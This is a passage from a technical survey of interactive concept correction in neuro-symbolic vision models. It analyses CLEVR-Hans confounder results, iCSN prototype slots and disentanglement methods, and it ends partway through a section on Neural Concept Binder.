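Stammer and colleagues tested their method on CLEVR-Hans, two data sets they built for the purpose. Each scene contains up to ten CLEVR solids, and its class depends on which objects appear together. In some classes, one of the defining objects has a confounding property, such as the large cube's gray color, that is fixed in the training and validation images but varies in the test images.

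### The class rules

CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, two of them with a confounder:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The large cube has a random color |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No change |

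CLEVR-Hans7 contains these as classes 1, 2 and 7, and adds four harder ones. In class 3, a cyan object stands in front of two red objects, and in the training and validation images the cyan object is always a small cube. The published rule also requires the cyan object to be small, but in the test images it can be any size. Class 4 requires at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. Class 5 requires three spheres in the left half of the image, and class 6 requires three metal cylinders in the right half. One in ten class 5 scenes also has the three metal cylinders.

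Every class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images, which makes 13,500 images in the smaller data set and 31,500 in the larger. As Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting explain in *CLEVR Hans*, the page that accompanies the data, a scene may contain some of the objects from another class's rule but never the complete combination. A large gray cube can therefore turn up in a scene of class 2, as long as there is no large cylinder with it. (The scenes of class 5 with three metal cylinders seem to be an exception.)

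### The gap between validation and test accuracy

Stammer and colleagues conclude that a model relies on the confounders if it does well on the validation images and badly on the test images. The validation images are new to the model, so a model that had only memorized its training images would do badly on them too. Since the validation and test images differ by design only in the confounders, a large drop in performance between them is good evidence that the model relies on the confounders.

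A rough calculation shows how much accuracy could drop on CLEVR-Hans3. It assumes that the test cubes are split evenly among the eight colors and that half of the test spheres are rubber. A model that required a gray cube would then classify about 12.5% of class 1 scenes correctly, and a model that required a metal sphere would classify about 50% of class 2 scenes correctly. A model with both shortcuts would average about 54% across the three classes if it still classified every class 3 scene correctly.

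A small gap between training and test accuracy is harder to interpret. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) reports one model whose test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was only 0.8 points below its training accuracy. But its test accuracy was 35.3%, and guessing among three classes gives 33.3%. The gap was small because the model had learned almost nothing, not even the shortcut.

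The classifier in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) compares each scene with stored cases. It scored 75.6% in validation and 75.1% in testing, which the paper takes as a sign that the classifier had learned more general rules. That may be right, but the classifier got about a quarter of the scenes wrong in both sets, and the half-point gap doesn't show why.

The gap also doesn't reveal shortcuts that work equally well in the validation and test sets. For example, a model might treat three metal cylinders on the right as proof of class 6. It would then misclassify one in ten class 5 scenes, but this share is the same in both sets, so the errors would create no gap.

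### Correction with the full rules

Stammer and colleagues compared their neuro-symbolic model with a plain convolutional network, a shortened ResNet-34. They trained each model with and without corrected explanations. The all-knowing simulated users supplied exact outlines of all objects that mattered for the class to the plain network, and the true class rules to the neuro-symbolic model.

The figures below are averages over five runs with different random starting weights:

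| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| Plain network, corrected visual explanations | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected symbolic explanations | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

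On CLEVR-Hans3, visual correction hardly changed the plain network's accuracy. The corrected maps highlighted the right objects, so the feedback had worked as intended, but a mask that marks a cube cannot separate its gray color from its shape. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same kind of correction raised test accuracy by almost five points. A plausible reason is that the added classes depend on positions and on several objects at once, and a mask can show which of ten objects matter.

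Correcting the symbolic explanations cut the neuro-symbolic model's error rate from 18.3% to 8.7% on CLEVR-Hans3, and from 9.0% to 5.0% on CLEVR-Hans7. The standard deviation between runs was about three percentage points on the smaller data set and less than one on the larger, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The uncorrected model's weakness appeared again in 2025, when *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* retrained it on CLEVR-Hans3 and it scored 98.86% in validation but 82.43% in testing.

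All the models recognized the three shared classes better when trained on CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger data set has more scenes in which a large gray cube appears without the rest of the class 1 combination. These scenes are counterexamples to the rule "gray cube means class 1". Adding classes can thus weaken a confounder even if nobody corrects the model.

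### One confounder did most of the damage

The overall test figures are balanced accuracies, that is, averages of the accuracy in each class. Stammer and colleagues also report that the uncorrected neuro-symbolic model scored 52.98% on class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3. If this is the share of class 1 scenes that the model recognized, the other two classes must have averaged

$$\frac{3\times 81.71-52.98}{2}\approx 96.1.$$

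Class 2 accuracy must then have been at least 92%, even if class 3 was perfect. That is far above the 50% expected of a model that required a metal sphere, so the material confounder did little harm. Class 1 accounts for about 86% of the errors. CLEVR-Hans3 therefore in effect tests the neuro-symbolic model on a single confounder, the gray cube.

The plain network also had trouble mainly with the color gray, not with the material. Stammer and colleagues shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels, and at that size the surface of a small sphere may be too hard to make out for the network to use the material as a confounder.

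The 53% score on class 1 is also far above the 12.5% expected of a model that required gray. The uncorrected model seems to have used gray as one clue among several and recognized many cubes of other colors from the remaining clues.

### Did the explanations improve as well?

Accuracy is indirect evidence about a model's reasons, so Stammer and colleagues also compared the symbolic explanations with ideal ones. For each test scene, they summed the absolute differences between each entry's score and its value in the ideal mask. Correction reduced the average sum by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 (from 4.99 to 1.37) and by 54% on CLEVR-Hans7 (from 7.26 to 3.35).

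The total error combines too little importance on relevant entries with too much on irrelevant ones. Stammer and colleagues list the error on relevant entries separately, so subtracting it from the total gives the error on irrelevant entries. On CLEVR-Hans3, the error fell by 67% on relevant entries and 79% on irrelevant ones. On CLEVR-Hans7, it fell by 47% and 66%. Training with the squared error therefore lowered the irrelevant scores as well as raising the relevant ones.

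However, training minimized nearly the same quantity that this comparison measures. The lower error shows that the correction carried over to new scenes, but the test accuracy is better evidence of whether the model's decisions also changed.

The explanations improved least in classes 3 and 5 of CLEVR-Hans7, where the error fell by 29%, compared with 62% to 73% in the other five classes. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer is poor at counting, since these classes require two red objects or three spheres. Poor counting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the error fell by 73% in class 4, which requires at least five small objects, and by 62% in class 6, which requires three metal cylinders. Class 3 is also the only class that depends on the relative positions of objects, and class 5 is the only one with two alternative rules.

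### What the corrected model still got wrong

Stammer and colleagues tested how much the pre-trained concept module's mistakes mattered by replacing its tables with the true ones. The corrected model then reached near-perfect test accuracy, so errors in the tables probably explain much of the remaining 8.7-point gap on CLEVR-Hans3.

Oddly, though, the same concept module was good enough for 100% accuracy in validation. Perhaps the reasoning module still used gray when something else in the table was wrong. The gray cube would then correct the prediction in a validation scene of class 1, but most test scenes would lack this clue. If so, the correction removed only part of the shortcut, and the rest became visible only when the concept module made a mistake.

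Model selection may have contributed. Stammer and colleagues kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each run. Since the validation images contain the confounders, this criterion cannot favor a version that has stopped using them. Users would face the same problem in practice, because they often have no images without the confounder.

For comparison, *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) combined a pre-trained Slot Attention module with the true class rules, written as logic programs, and scored more than 98% on every part of CLEVR-Hans3, including the test images. The corrected model of Stammer and colleagues received equivalent information through its explanations and reached 91.31%. When the full rules were known, writing them as logic programs worked better than teaching them to a network.

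### A single rule: "never gray"

Stammer and colleagues also trained the model with the gradient penalty and a single global rule against gray. Accuracy on class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%. Accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%, a difference that could be due to chance, since the standard deviation over five runs was 6.5 points.

The same calculation as before gives the average for the other two classes after the correction:

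$$\frac{3\times 83.26-83.50}{2}\approx 83.1.$$

The average for the other two classes thus fell from about 96% to about 83%. Stammer and colleagues do not report this fall, but it follows from their averages if the class 1 figure is again taken as the share of class 1 scenes recognized. On that assumption, class 1 gained 30.5 points while the other two classes lost a combined 25.9.

Several things could have caused the loss. Gray may have helped the model keep other scenes out of class 1. Without it, a poorly learned rule might accept any scene with a large cube, and such cubes also occur by chance in classes 2 and 3. The model may instead have relied on the confounder that the rule did not cover, the metal of the small sphere, and so misclassified class 2 scenes with a rubber sphere. The penalty may also have disturbed training, since it acts on every object in every scene. Consistent with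 this, the spread between runs rose from 3.1 to 6.5 points.

Validation accuracy would help to decide between these explanations. It would still be high if the model had switched to the metal sphere, whereas a poorly learned rule or disturbed training should lower it as well as test accuracy. Stammer and colleagues report only test accuracy for this experiment.

If the model did switch shortcuts, a second round of feedback could also forbid "metal", but the experiment had only one round. Instead of penalizing explanations, *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) set the activations of its "gray" concept to zero, which reduced the confounder's effect more than such a penalty did.

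### Rule learners that leave out gray

Later work has reached higher accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 without feedback on explanations. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) kept a pre-trained Slot Attention module but replaced the neural reasoning module with a search for logical rules. Its system, NEUMANN, scored 97.43% on the test images, and an earlier system, αILP, scored 97.52%. For class 1, NEUMANN found the rule "there is a large cube and a large cylinder", which does not include color.

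This works because the search starts from general rules and makes them more specific step by step, while the researchers check accuracy on the validation images. Once the rule contains the large cube and the large cylinder, adding "gray" doesn't improve accuracy, so a short search ends without it. A neural network has no such bias toward the shorter rule.

The comparison with the 2021 model somewhat favors the rule learners. They solved three yes-or-no tasks, one per class, whereas Stammer and colleagues' model had to choose among three classes at once. The researchers also gave the rule learners the vocabulary for the rules and a starting rule with two objects, the number in every true rule of CLEVR-Hans3.

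Rule learning also depends heavily on the concept module. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, report that NEUMANN's test accuracy drops from 97.43% to 68.15% without pre-trained perception. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) adapted BLIP, a model trained on images and text, to list the objects in a scene. After training on the 9,000 images of CLEVR-Hans3, BLIP described every object correctly in 41% of the test scenes, and the learned rules were 83% accurate. With the 70,000 images of the original CLEVR data, these figures rose to 93% and 100%.

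Peng and colleagues tried to do without a specially trained concept module. They used Qwen-7B, a small multimodal language model, to describe the scenes and suggest the general form of a rule. A logic program then searched for rules of that form. The system scored 81.85% on the test images, about the same as the uncorrected 2021 model. Qwen-7B scored 51.60% when it predicted the class directly.

### Neural classifiers with better concepts or a little more data

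*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) keeps a neural reasoning module but limits its input. A concept module, trained without concept labels, describes each scene with 64 entries. One network selects 12 entries meant to help with the classification, and a second selects 12 meant to mislead. The classifier receives only one selection at a time and must either name the class or abstain. It trains on both, so it should learn to base its answers on entries that are hard to misuse. After training, it receives only the helpful selection.

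With fully confounded training data, this model scored 94.21% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images and 92.23% on the CLEVR-Hans7 ones. The paper's text describes it as the most accurate of the models compared in this setting, which is true only for CLEVR-Hans7. On CLEVR-Hans3, a nonlinear classifier that used all the concepts did slightly better, at 95.04%.

This simpler classifier is much like the uncorrected 2021 model, which scored 81.71%. It differs mainly in its concept module, but also in details of training. Together, these changes raised the score by about 13 points, more than the 9.6 points that Stammer and colleagues gained by correcting explanations. How strongly a model relies on a confounder seems to depend a lot on how its concept module represents the scene.

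Turan and colleagues then added images without the confounders to the training and validation data. When these images made up 1% of the data, their model's test accuracy rose to 97.11% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 94.68% on CLEVR-Hans7. At 5%, it reached 98.88% and 96.24%.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to reduce the number of concept labels needed. They started from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model, and trained their concept module on images, only a small share of which had labels for the objects' attributes. During training, a penalty discouraged correlations between the internal representations of different concept categories, so that the representation of "gray" would not mix with that of "cube". A separate rule learner then learned rules from the finished tables.

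This system scored 97.0% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images with labels for 5% of the images, and 98.4% with labels for 15%. On CLEVR-Hans7 it scored only 87.6% and 89.1%. The rule learner is part of the reason, since it scored just 93.56% on CLEVR-Hans7 even when given the true concepts.

The test results side by side:

| Model | Extra information about the task | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
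| Stammer and colleagues, uncorrected | None | 81.71 | 90.97 |
| Stammer and colleagues, corrected | Full class rules, as feedback on explanations | 91.31 | 94.96 |
| Turan and colleagues, all concepts | None | 95.04 | 90.69 |
| Turan and colleagues, selected concepts | None | 94.21 | 92.23 |
| Turan and colleagues, selected concepts | 5% clean images | 98.88 | 96.24 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Concept labels for 5% of images | 97.0 | 87.6 |
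| Tiwari and colleagues | Concept labels for 15% of images | 98.4 | 89.1 |

### What a user still adds

Correcting explanations no longer gives the best accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3. On CLEVR-Hans7, the corrected 2021 model still does better than later models trained only on confounded images, but adding a small number of clean images to the training data was enough to surpass it.

Collecting clean images, however, requires knowing which feature is the confounder, or at least having a source of images in which that feature is not linked to the class. A person who notices "gray" in an explanation can identify the confounder and so knows which images to look for. Corrections and clean images could therefore complement each other.

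The rule learners need no clean images, but they rely on the intended rule being the most general one that fits the data. This holds in CLEVR-Hans3, where each confounder is an extra condition added to the true rule, so the search only has to leave it out. In Color-MNIST, however, "all nines have this color" is a much simpler rule than any description of a nine's shape, so a search that starts with simple rules would find the shortcut first.

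Even in CLEVR-Hans3, as with the waterbirds, the images and labels do not determine which attributes belong to a rule. In the training images, the large sphere of class 3 is always blue, and the large cube of class 1 is always gray. A rule learner keeps blue in the rule for class 3 because scenes of other classes can also contain a large and a small sphere in other colors, so the rule must include the colors to tell the classes apart. It drops gray from the rule for class 1 because no other class combines a large cube with a large cylinder.

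Suppose someone actually wanted class 1 to mean "a large gray cube and a large cylinder". The training and validation images could be the same, and NEUMANN's search would then return the same rule, which would now be wrong. Only new images or a statement from a user can show which meaning is intended. The statement can be as short as "the color of the cube doesn't matter", whereas labeling 5% of the training images requires describing every object in 450 scenes.

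## Learning concepts as prototypes that a user can inspect and reassign

The corrections in *Right for the Right Concept* change only the reasoning module, so they cannot repair a concept module that includes gray in its concept of a cube. Stammer's team addressed such errors a year later in *Interactive Disentanglement* (2022). Their interactive Concept Swapping Network (iCSN) learns concepts from pairs of images, without labels for individual concepts. It stores each concept in a prototype slot, a learned vector that represents the whole concept (unlike a part-prototype, which matches a piece of an image). A user can inspect what each slot represents, then forbid the slot, reassign it or fill it with a new concept.

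The network only describes an image in terms of its slots and does not classify anything, so it corresponds to a concept module alone.

### Separate factors in separate places

A representation is disentangled if each factor that varies in the data, such as color or shape, has its own part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give the usual intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor in the representation. In an ordinary network, almost every number in the representation may shift a little when an object changes from red to blue. A user cannot correct "color" in such a representation because no particular part of it encodes color.

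Locatello and colleagues proved that a network cannot find the factors from images alone without further assumptions about the model and the data. For any set of two or more independent factors $z$, there is a function $f$ that mixes them completely, so that every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every factor, while $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. In the simplest case, two independent factors follow the same bell curve, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives two blends that are also independent and follow that curve. A generator that starts from the blends can produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the images provide no basis for preferring the original factors.

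The proof doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data have structure that a well-chosen method might exploit. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels, and disentangled codes didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. For the iCSN, though, the main benefit of a disentangled code is that a person can read and change it.

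### Pairs that share a category

An iCSN gets its extra information from pairs of images that share a property, such as the color of an object. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, call this match pairing. The training algorithm receives the category in which the two images match (color) but not the value they share (red). This information can be much easier to supply than labels. Shu and colleagues point out that collecting pictures of different people wearing the same glasses is simpler than defining names for styles of glasses.

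They also split disentanglement into two properties. Let $z_I$ be the part of the code assigned to one category and $z_{\setminus I}$ the rest. A generator $G$ turns codes into images, and $m_I$ measures the category perfectly in any image. The code is consistent for this category if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|m_I(G(z_I,z_{\setminus I}))-m_I(G(z_I,z'_{\setminus I}))\big\|^2=0,$$

where $z'_{\setminus I}$ is a fresh draw of the rest. If the category is size, this means that the size of the object stays the same as long as the size code does. The code is restrictive if

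$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|m_{\setminus I}(G(z_I,z_{\setminus I}))-m_{\setminus I}(G(z'_I,z_{\setminus I}))\big\|^2=0,$$

so that changing only the size code leaves everything except size alone. Disentanglement requires both.

Shu and colleagues proved that pairs sharing one category can guarantee consistency for it, but not restrictiveness. For example, suppose a model uses its first color slot for red among small objects and blue among large ones, and its second color slot for the reverse. Changing the size code from small to large then turns a red object blue, which violates restrictiveness. Pairs that share a size never expose this, because each slot has a stable meaning within a size. Pairs that share a color do, because a small red circle and a large red circle land in different color slots.

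When there are pairs for every category, the guarantees together imply full disentanglement. The proof covers only generators that reproduce the distribution of image pairs exactly. An iCSN is not trained to do this, so the proof gives reason to expect that pairs will help but does not guarantee it.

In practice, the two properties often occur together even when a model is trained for only one. Shu and colleagues measured both in 864 such models, each trained on a single factor, and found a strong correlation. The supervision did not guarantee this, so they attribute it to the models' own biases. The success of a method like the iCSN may likewise depend on its architecture as well as its training pairs.

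### From an image to eighteen numbers

The iCSN's encoder is a convolutional network that turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers, in which all the factors are still mixed. Three read-out encoders, one per concept category, then process this vector in parallel. Each is a single linear layer with a simple nonlinearity and extracts a vector $\phi_j$ of 128 numbers for category $j$. Every category also has a codebook of six prototype slots $p_j^1,\dots,p_j^6$, which start with random values and change during training.

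The network compares $\phi_j$ with the slots in two softmax steps. The first turns their dot products into scores that lie between zero and one and add up to one (leaving out any constant scaling):

$$s_j^k=\frac{\exp(\phi_j\cdot p_j^k)}{\sum_{l=1}^{6}\exp(\phi_j\cdot p_j^l)}.$$

The second sharpens the scores, by an amount that depends on a temperature $\tau$:

$$\Pi_j^k=\frac{\exp(s_j^k/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{6}\exp(s_j^l/\tau)}.$$

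Suppose two slots score 0.5 and 0.3 in the first step, leaving aside the other four. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives 5 and 3, so the leading slot receives $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$ of the weight. Dividing by 0.01 gives 50 and 30, so the leading slot receives all but about two billionths of the weight.

In their main experiment, Stammer's team trained for 8,000 passes, starting at a temperature of 2 and lowering it every 1,000 passes to 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, down to 0.00001. Because the first step keeps the scores between zero and one, the temperature limits how much of the weight one slot can get. If one slot scores one and the other five score zero, the top slot gets 25% of the weight at a temperature of 2, 60% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. Early in training, every image therefore has to be represented by a blend of slots, but from the third stage on it can be represented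 almost entirely by one.

The three sets of weights form the code $y$, which has 18 numbers, and a decoder has to redraw the image from these alone. Once each category selects exactly one slot, only $6^3=216$ codes remain, so the decoder can draw at most 216 different pictures. Such a code can't represent the exact shade of a red object, for instance, unless that shade has its own slot.

### The swap

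During training the images arrive in pairs, $x$ and $x'$, together with the category $v$ that they share. Before the decoder draws them, the network exchanges their weights for that category:

$$y=[\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi'_v,\dots,\Pi_J],\qquad y'=[\Pi'_1,\dots,\Pi_v,\dots,\Pi'_J].$$

The decoder must then reproduce each image from a code that is partly the other's. The loss is the reconstruction error over all $N$ pairs,

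$$L_{\text{rec}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(x_i,\mathrm{dec}(y_i)\big)+\ell\big(x'_i,\mathrm{dec}(y'_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the drawing is from the original, pixel by pixel.

For example, a red circle and a red square share their color, so the network exchanges their color weights. If those weights also contained information about shape, the swap would bring some of the square's shape into the circle's drawing and make it less accurate. The error is therefore lowest when the color weights represent only color. The position of the swap also determines which codebook belongs to which category, because pairs with matching colors always exchange the same six numbers.

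Merging two concepts in one slot also raises the loss, because the decoder gets the same code for both and can only draw something in between. However, the loss does not penalize the opposite error, in which two slots represent one concept. Suppose some red images use the second color slot and others the fifth. After a swap, one red object is drawn from the other's slot, but both slots decode to red, so the reconstruction is just as good. Such duplicates can occur because each category has six slots and fewer than six concepts to represent. A person who wants to say something about "red" then has to find both slots.

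### What a user sees and can change

The user can inspect a slot by looking at the training images that select it, grouped together, or by setting the slot's weight to one and having the decoder draw the prototype. The group shows what the encoder puts into the slot, and the drawing shows what the decoder produces from it. These can differ. If a slot has collected many circles and a few pentagons, the decoder's best compromise looks much like a circle, so the user can see the pentagons only in the group.

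Depending on what they find, the user can give several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the user supplies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Never use this slot" | The slot | Squared distance of its weight from zero |
| "These images belong in this slot" | A set of images and a slot | Squared distance of their weight from one |
| A new concept, such as "half-circle" | Images of the concept and an empty slot | Squared distance of their weight from one |
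| A new category, such as spots | New pairs that match in this category, and a new codebook | Reconstruction error with a swap in the new category |

Written out, with $y_{i,jk}$ for the weight that image $i$ gives to slot $k$ of category $j$, the two feedback losses are

$$L_{\text{forbid}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_{i,jk}^2,\qquad L_{\text{assign}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big(1-y_{i,jk}\big)^2.$$

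Here $S$ is the set of images that the user has chosen, and $N$ counts the images in the batch. (The supplement to *Interactive Disentanglement* gives the position of the weight in the code as $j\cdot k+k$. This would put slot 2 of category 1 and slot 1 of category 3 in the same place, so the first $k$ is presumably a misprint for the number of slots, $K$.)

Forbidding a slot moves images out of it but doesn't determine where they go. If pentagons and circles share a slot and the user forbids it, both groups could move to the same new slot and remain merged. Assigning the pentagons to an empty slot separates them. The six weights of a category add up to one, so raising one weight to its maximum also sets the other five to zero.

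Half-circles need only an empty slot because they are another shape. Spots need their own codebook and read-out encoder, because a spotted object can have any shape, size and color, and the existing codebooks cannot represent whether an object has spots. Teaching the network about spots is thus closer to the original training than to a correction. Teso and colleagues describe the two routes as direct feedback on the prototype activations and paired samples that have the desired concept.

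Adding concepts later can make the network forget earlier ones, since the feedback losses apply only to the slots the user is editing. Continued training on the old pairs would help preserve the rest. *CI-CBM*, a later concept bottleneck model that learns new classes over several phases, includes a separate term that keeps the activations of old concepts close to their previous values. Removing this term clearly hurt accuracy, but weighting it very heavily kept the model from adapting. The method also filters out proposed concepts that duplicate existing ones, which roughly halved the number of active concepts after 20 phases.

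### When the slots are too firmly set

The temperature that makes the codes readable also makes them hard to correct. With two slots in play, the effect of a small change in a slot's score on its weight is

$$\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial s}=\frac{\Pi(1-\Pi)}{\tau}$$

when the other score stays fixed. If $\Pi$ is almost exactly zero or one, this slope vanishes, and the feedback loss has nothing to act on however wrong the assignment is.

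Stammer's team therefore raised the temperature from 0.00001 back to 0.0001 before applying feedback. This makes a large difference when the scores of two slots are close. With a gap of 0.001 between two slots' scores, the slope is about $10^{-39}$ at the lower temperature and about 0.45 at the higher one. With a gap of 0.01, the slope is negligible at both temperatures. By this arithmetic, the corrections can only have worked directly on images whose scores for the two slots were nearly tied.

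Undoing a confident mistake would require an even higher temperature, which would also loosen the slots that are already right. How quickly the temperature falls during training and how far it rises for feedback therefore affect what the user can still correct.

### The Elementary Concept Reasoning results

The team created a data set called Elementary Concept Reasoning, in which each image shows one simple geometric object in the center. The objects differ in shape, size and color. The team then probed the codes by training a decision tree and a logistic regression to identify an object's concepts from its code. Before any interaction, the tree was correct in 99.92% of cases and the regression in 99.87%. After simulated feedback, both reached 100%.

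The baselines were four variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few random variables and then reconstruct it. They scored lower than the iCSN, but the comparison is uneven. Each baseline had three latent variables, so those with continuous variables described an image with three numbers, while the iCSN used 18. Only Cat-VAE, whose three variables had six categories each, had a code of the same form as the iCSN's. The baselines also trained for 2,000 passes, a quarter as many as the iCSN.

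One of them, Ada-VAE, comes from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). Like an iCSN, it learns from pairs of images that share some factors, but it is designed for pairs where nobody has specified which factors are shared. An iCSN needs that information. Saying whether the colors match in every pair is close to labeling the colors, particularly if the same images appear in several pairs, because the matches then link the images into groups that only need names.

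A more informative comparison changes only one step of the iCSN. When the team averaged the two images' weights for the shared category instead of swapping them, probing accuracy fell to about 69%, probably because averaging keeps half of each image's own weights. If the circle's color weights contain a trace of its shape, half of that trace still reaches the decoder and may help it draw the circle. Swapping replaces the whole trace with the square's.

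The network's accuracy was almost perfect before users gave feedback, so feedback raised it by only about a tenth of a point. The codes improved more visibly, with images of the same concept using the same slot more consistently. Probing largely misses this improvement, because a probe learns its own mapping from codes to names. If red occupies two slots, the decision tree learns that both mean red, but a user who forbids one of those slots has dealt with only some of the red objects. A stricter test would match slots and names one to one, then count how often the resulting description of an image is right.

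The feedback also contained no errors. The simulated user chose images by their true labels, so every image assigned to the pentagon slot showed a pentagon. The experiments therefore show that correct feedback can rearrange the slots, at least on images this simple, but they did not test how many mistakes the method tolerates.

### Can a pentagon and a circle share a slot?

Pentagons and circles reportedly shared a prototype slot before the user stepped in, which is hard to reconcile with the probing results. Suppose these two shapes made up a quarter of the images and had identical codes. A probe could then only guess between them, and would misname the shape in one image out of eight. Even if this happened in only one of five training runs, and the score was averaged over all three categories, it would add 0.8 points of error, whereas the reported error was about 0.1 points.

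The codes of the two shapes must therefore have differed somewhere, unless the example came from a run not included in the reported averages. Perhaps circles used only the shared slot, while pentagons split their weight between it and a second slot. A probe could then tell the shapes apart, even though a user looking at the shared slot would still see both. But at the final temperature, such a split requires two almost identical scores, so it would be fragile.

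The difference may also have ended up in another category. The size codebook has six slots but few sizes to represent, so it could hold "small pentagon" and "small circle" separately. Swapping discourages this, because a small pentagon and a small circle exchange their size weights and each would be drawn as the other shape. But pairs that share only a color keep their own size weights, and for them the extra detail improves the drawing.

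Training a probe for shape on the six shape weights alone would help decide between these explanations. If the probe confused pentagons with circles, the information that distinguishes them would have to be in the other codebooks. That would be a serious fault, because a user who corrected an object's size might unintentionally change its shape.

### Factors without pairs

Several later methods do not need paired images. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) gives each dimension of the code its own short list of permitted values, much as the iCSN gives each category its own codebook, except that the entries are single numbers. Using a small, fixed set is meant to make it easier for the network to give each value a constant meaning. The impossibility proof still applies, so methods without pairs must rely on a built-in preference of this kind.

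A different preference underlies the method of Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*. They represent an image as a sum of bound vectors,

$$z=s_1\otimes v_1+\dots+s_m\otimes v_m,$$

where each $s_i$ is a fixed random vector that acts as an address, and $v_i$ is the value stored there. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for circular convolution, which combines two vectors into a third that resembles neither. Combining $z$ with an approximate inverse of $s_i$ recovers a noisy copy of $v_i$, and the network replaces this copy with the nearest entry from a learned codebook. Ideally an address comes to stand for a category and the value for a concept. Across four data sets, the method had the best overall score on five of six standard measures of disentanglement, with improvements of roughly 5–10% on the main ones.

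However, all the pairs are stored in the same vector, so retrieving one also picks up noise from the others, and the signal-to-noise ratio is $1/m$. Adding a category for spots would therefore make retrieving the existing ones slightly noisier, whereas in an iCSN it would only make the code longer.

Swapping has become a common test for such methods. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) takes one factor from a target image, puts it into the code of a source image and generates the result. On two data sets of simple rendered scenes, this transferred attributes such as the color of a wall or the shape of an object and preserved the rest. *LinSlot* (October 2026) applies the test to scenes with several objects by swapping parts of the code between two objects in the same image. All the methods it compares passed on an easy version of CLEVR. On a harder version, even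 the best run of SysBinder, an earlier method, had trouble with size.

The restriction to single objects in the center of the image is therefore no longer fundamental, although these scenes are still computer-generated. Without pairs, the user no longer knows which part of the code belongs to which category. Someone has to work this out by looking at the swapped images, a step that *Neural Concept Binder* combines with later editing.

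### Prototypes with labels

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) instead train with concept labels. Their model cuts an image into parts, matches each part to a learned prototype, and looks up that prototype's concepts in a table. Each row shows a picture of one prototype and lists its concepts, such as "small, cyan, sphere, metal". If the list doesn't fit the picture, the user can correct the list, delete the row, or add a new prototype. Correcting a row only means changing values in the table, so it needs no gradient and avoids the iCSN's trouble with temperature.

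A prototype's appearance may also differ from what the encoder uses it for. To address this, the model turns each prototype into a picture, encodes the picture again, and uses only the result, so a prototype cannot contain information that is missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the model also replaces every prototype with the closest real image part so that the pictures look realistic.

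To test the edits, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on pairs of colored digits, with some of the concept labels wrong. As a result, some prototypes showed one digit but had the label of another. Deleting the mislabeled prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. These gains are much larger than the gain of a tenth of a point in the iCSN experiments, where very few errors remained to be corrected.

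On photographs of celebrities' faces, without any edits, the model scored 78.5% on concept recognition, compared with 81.3% for a standard concept bottleneck model. More prototypes can improve accuracy, as Colamonaco and colleagues found on CLEVR-Hans3, but each one adds a row for the user to check.

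## Editing a stored dictionary of concepts

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024), also from Stammer's group in Darmstadt, introduces NCB, a concept module that learns from unlabeled images with several objects. It doesn't need the concept labels used by Colamonaco and colleagues' editable table, or the image pairs with a known match used by an iCSN. NCB stores its concepts in a table of example codes, each with a symbol. A user can change the symbols, remove examples or add new ones, and the edit takes effect at the next lookup without retraining the concept module.

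### From a continuous code to a table

NCB starts from a network called SysBinder, which Singh, Kim and Ahn (2023), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, designed to separate the properties of an object as well as the objects in a scene. SysBinder uses Slot Attention to give each object a slot, then divides the slot into blocks of equal length. Ideally one block holds the object's color and another its shape. Each block has its own list of learned vectors, the rows of a matrix $M^j$, and the network expresses block $j$ of object $i$ as a blend of them:

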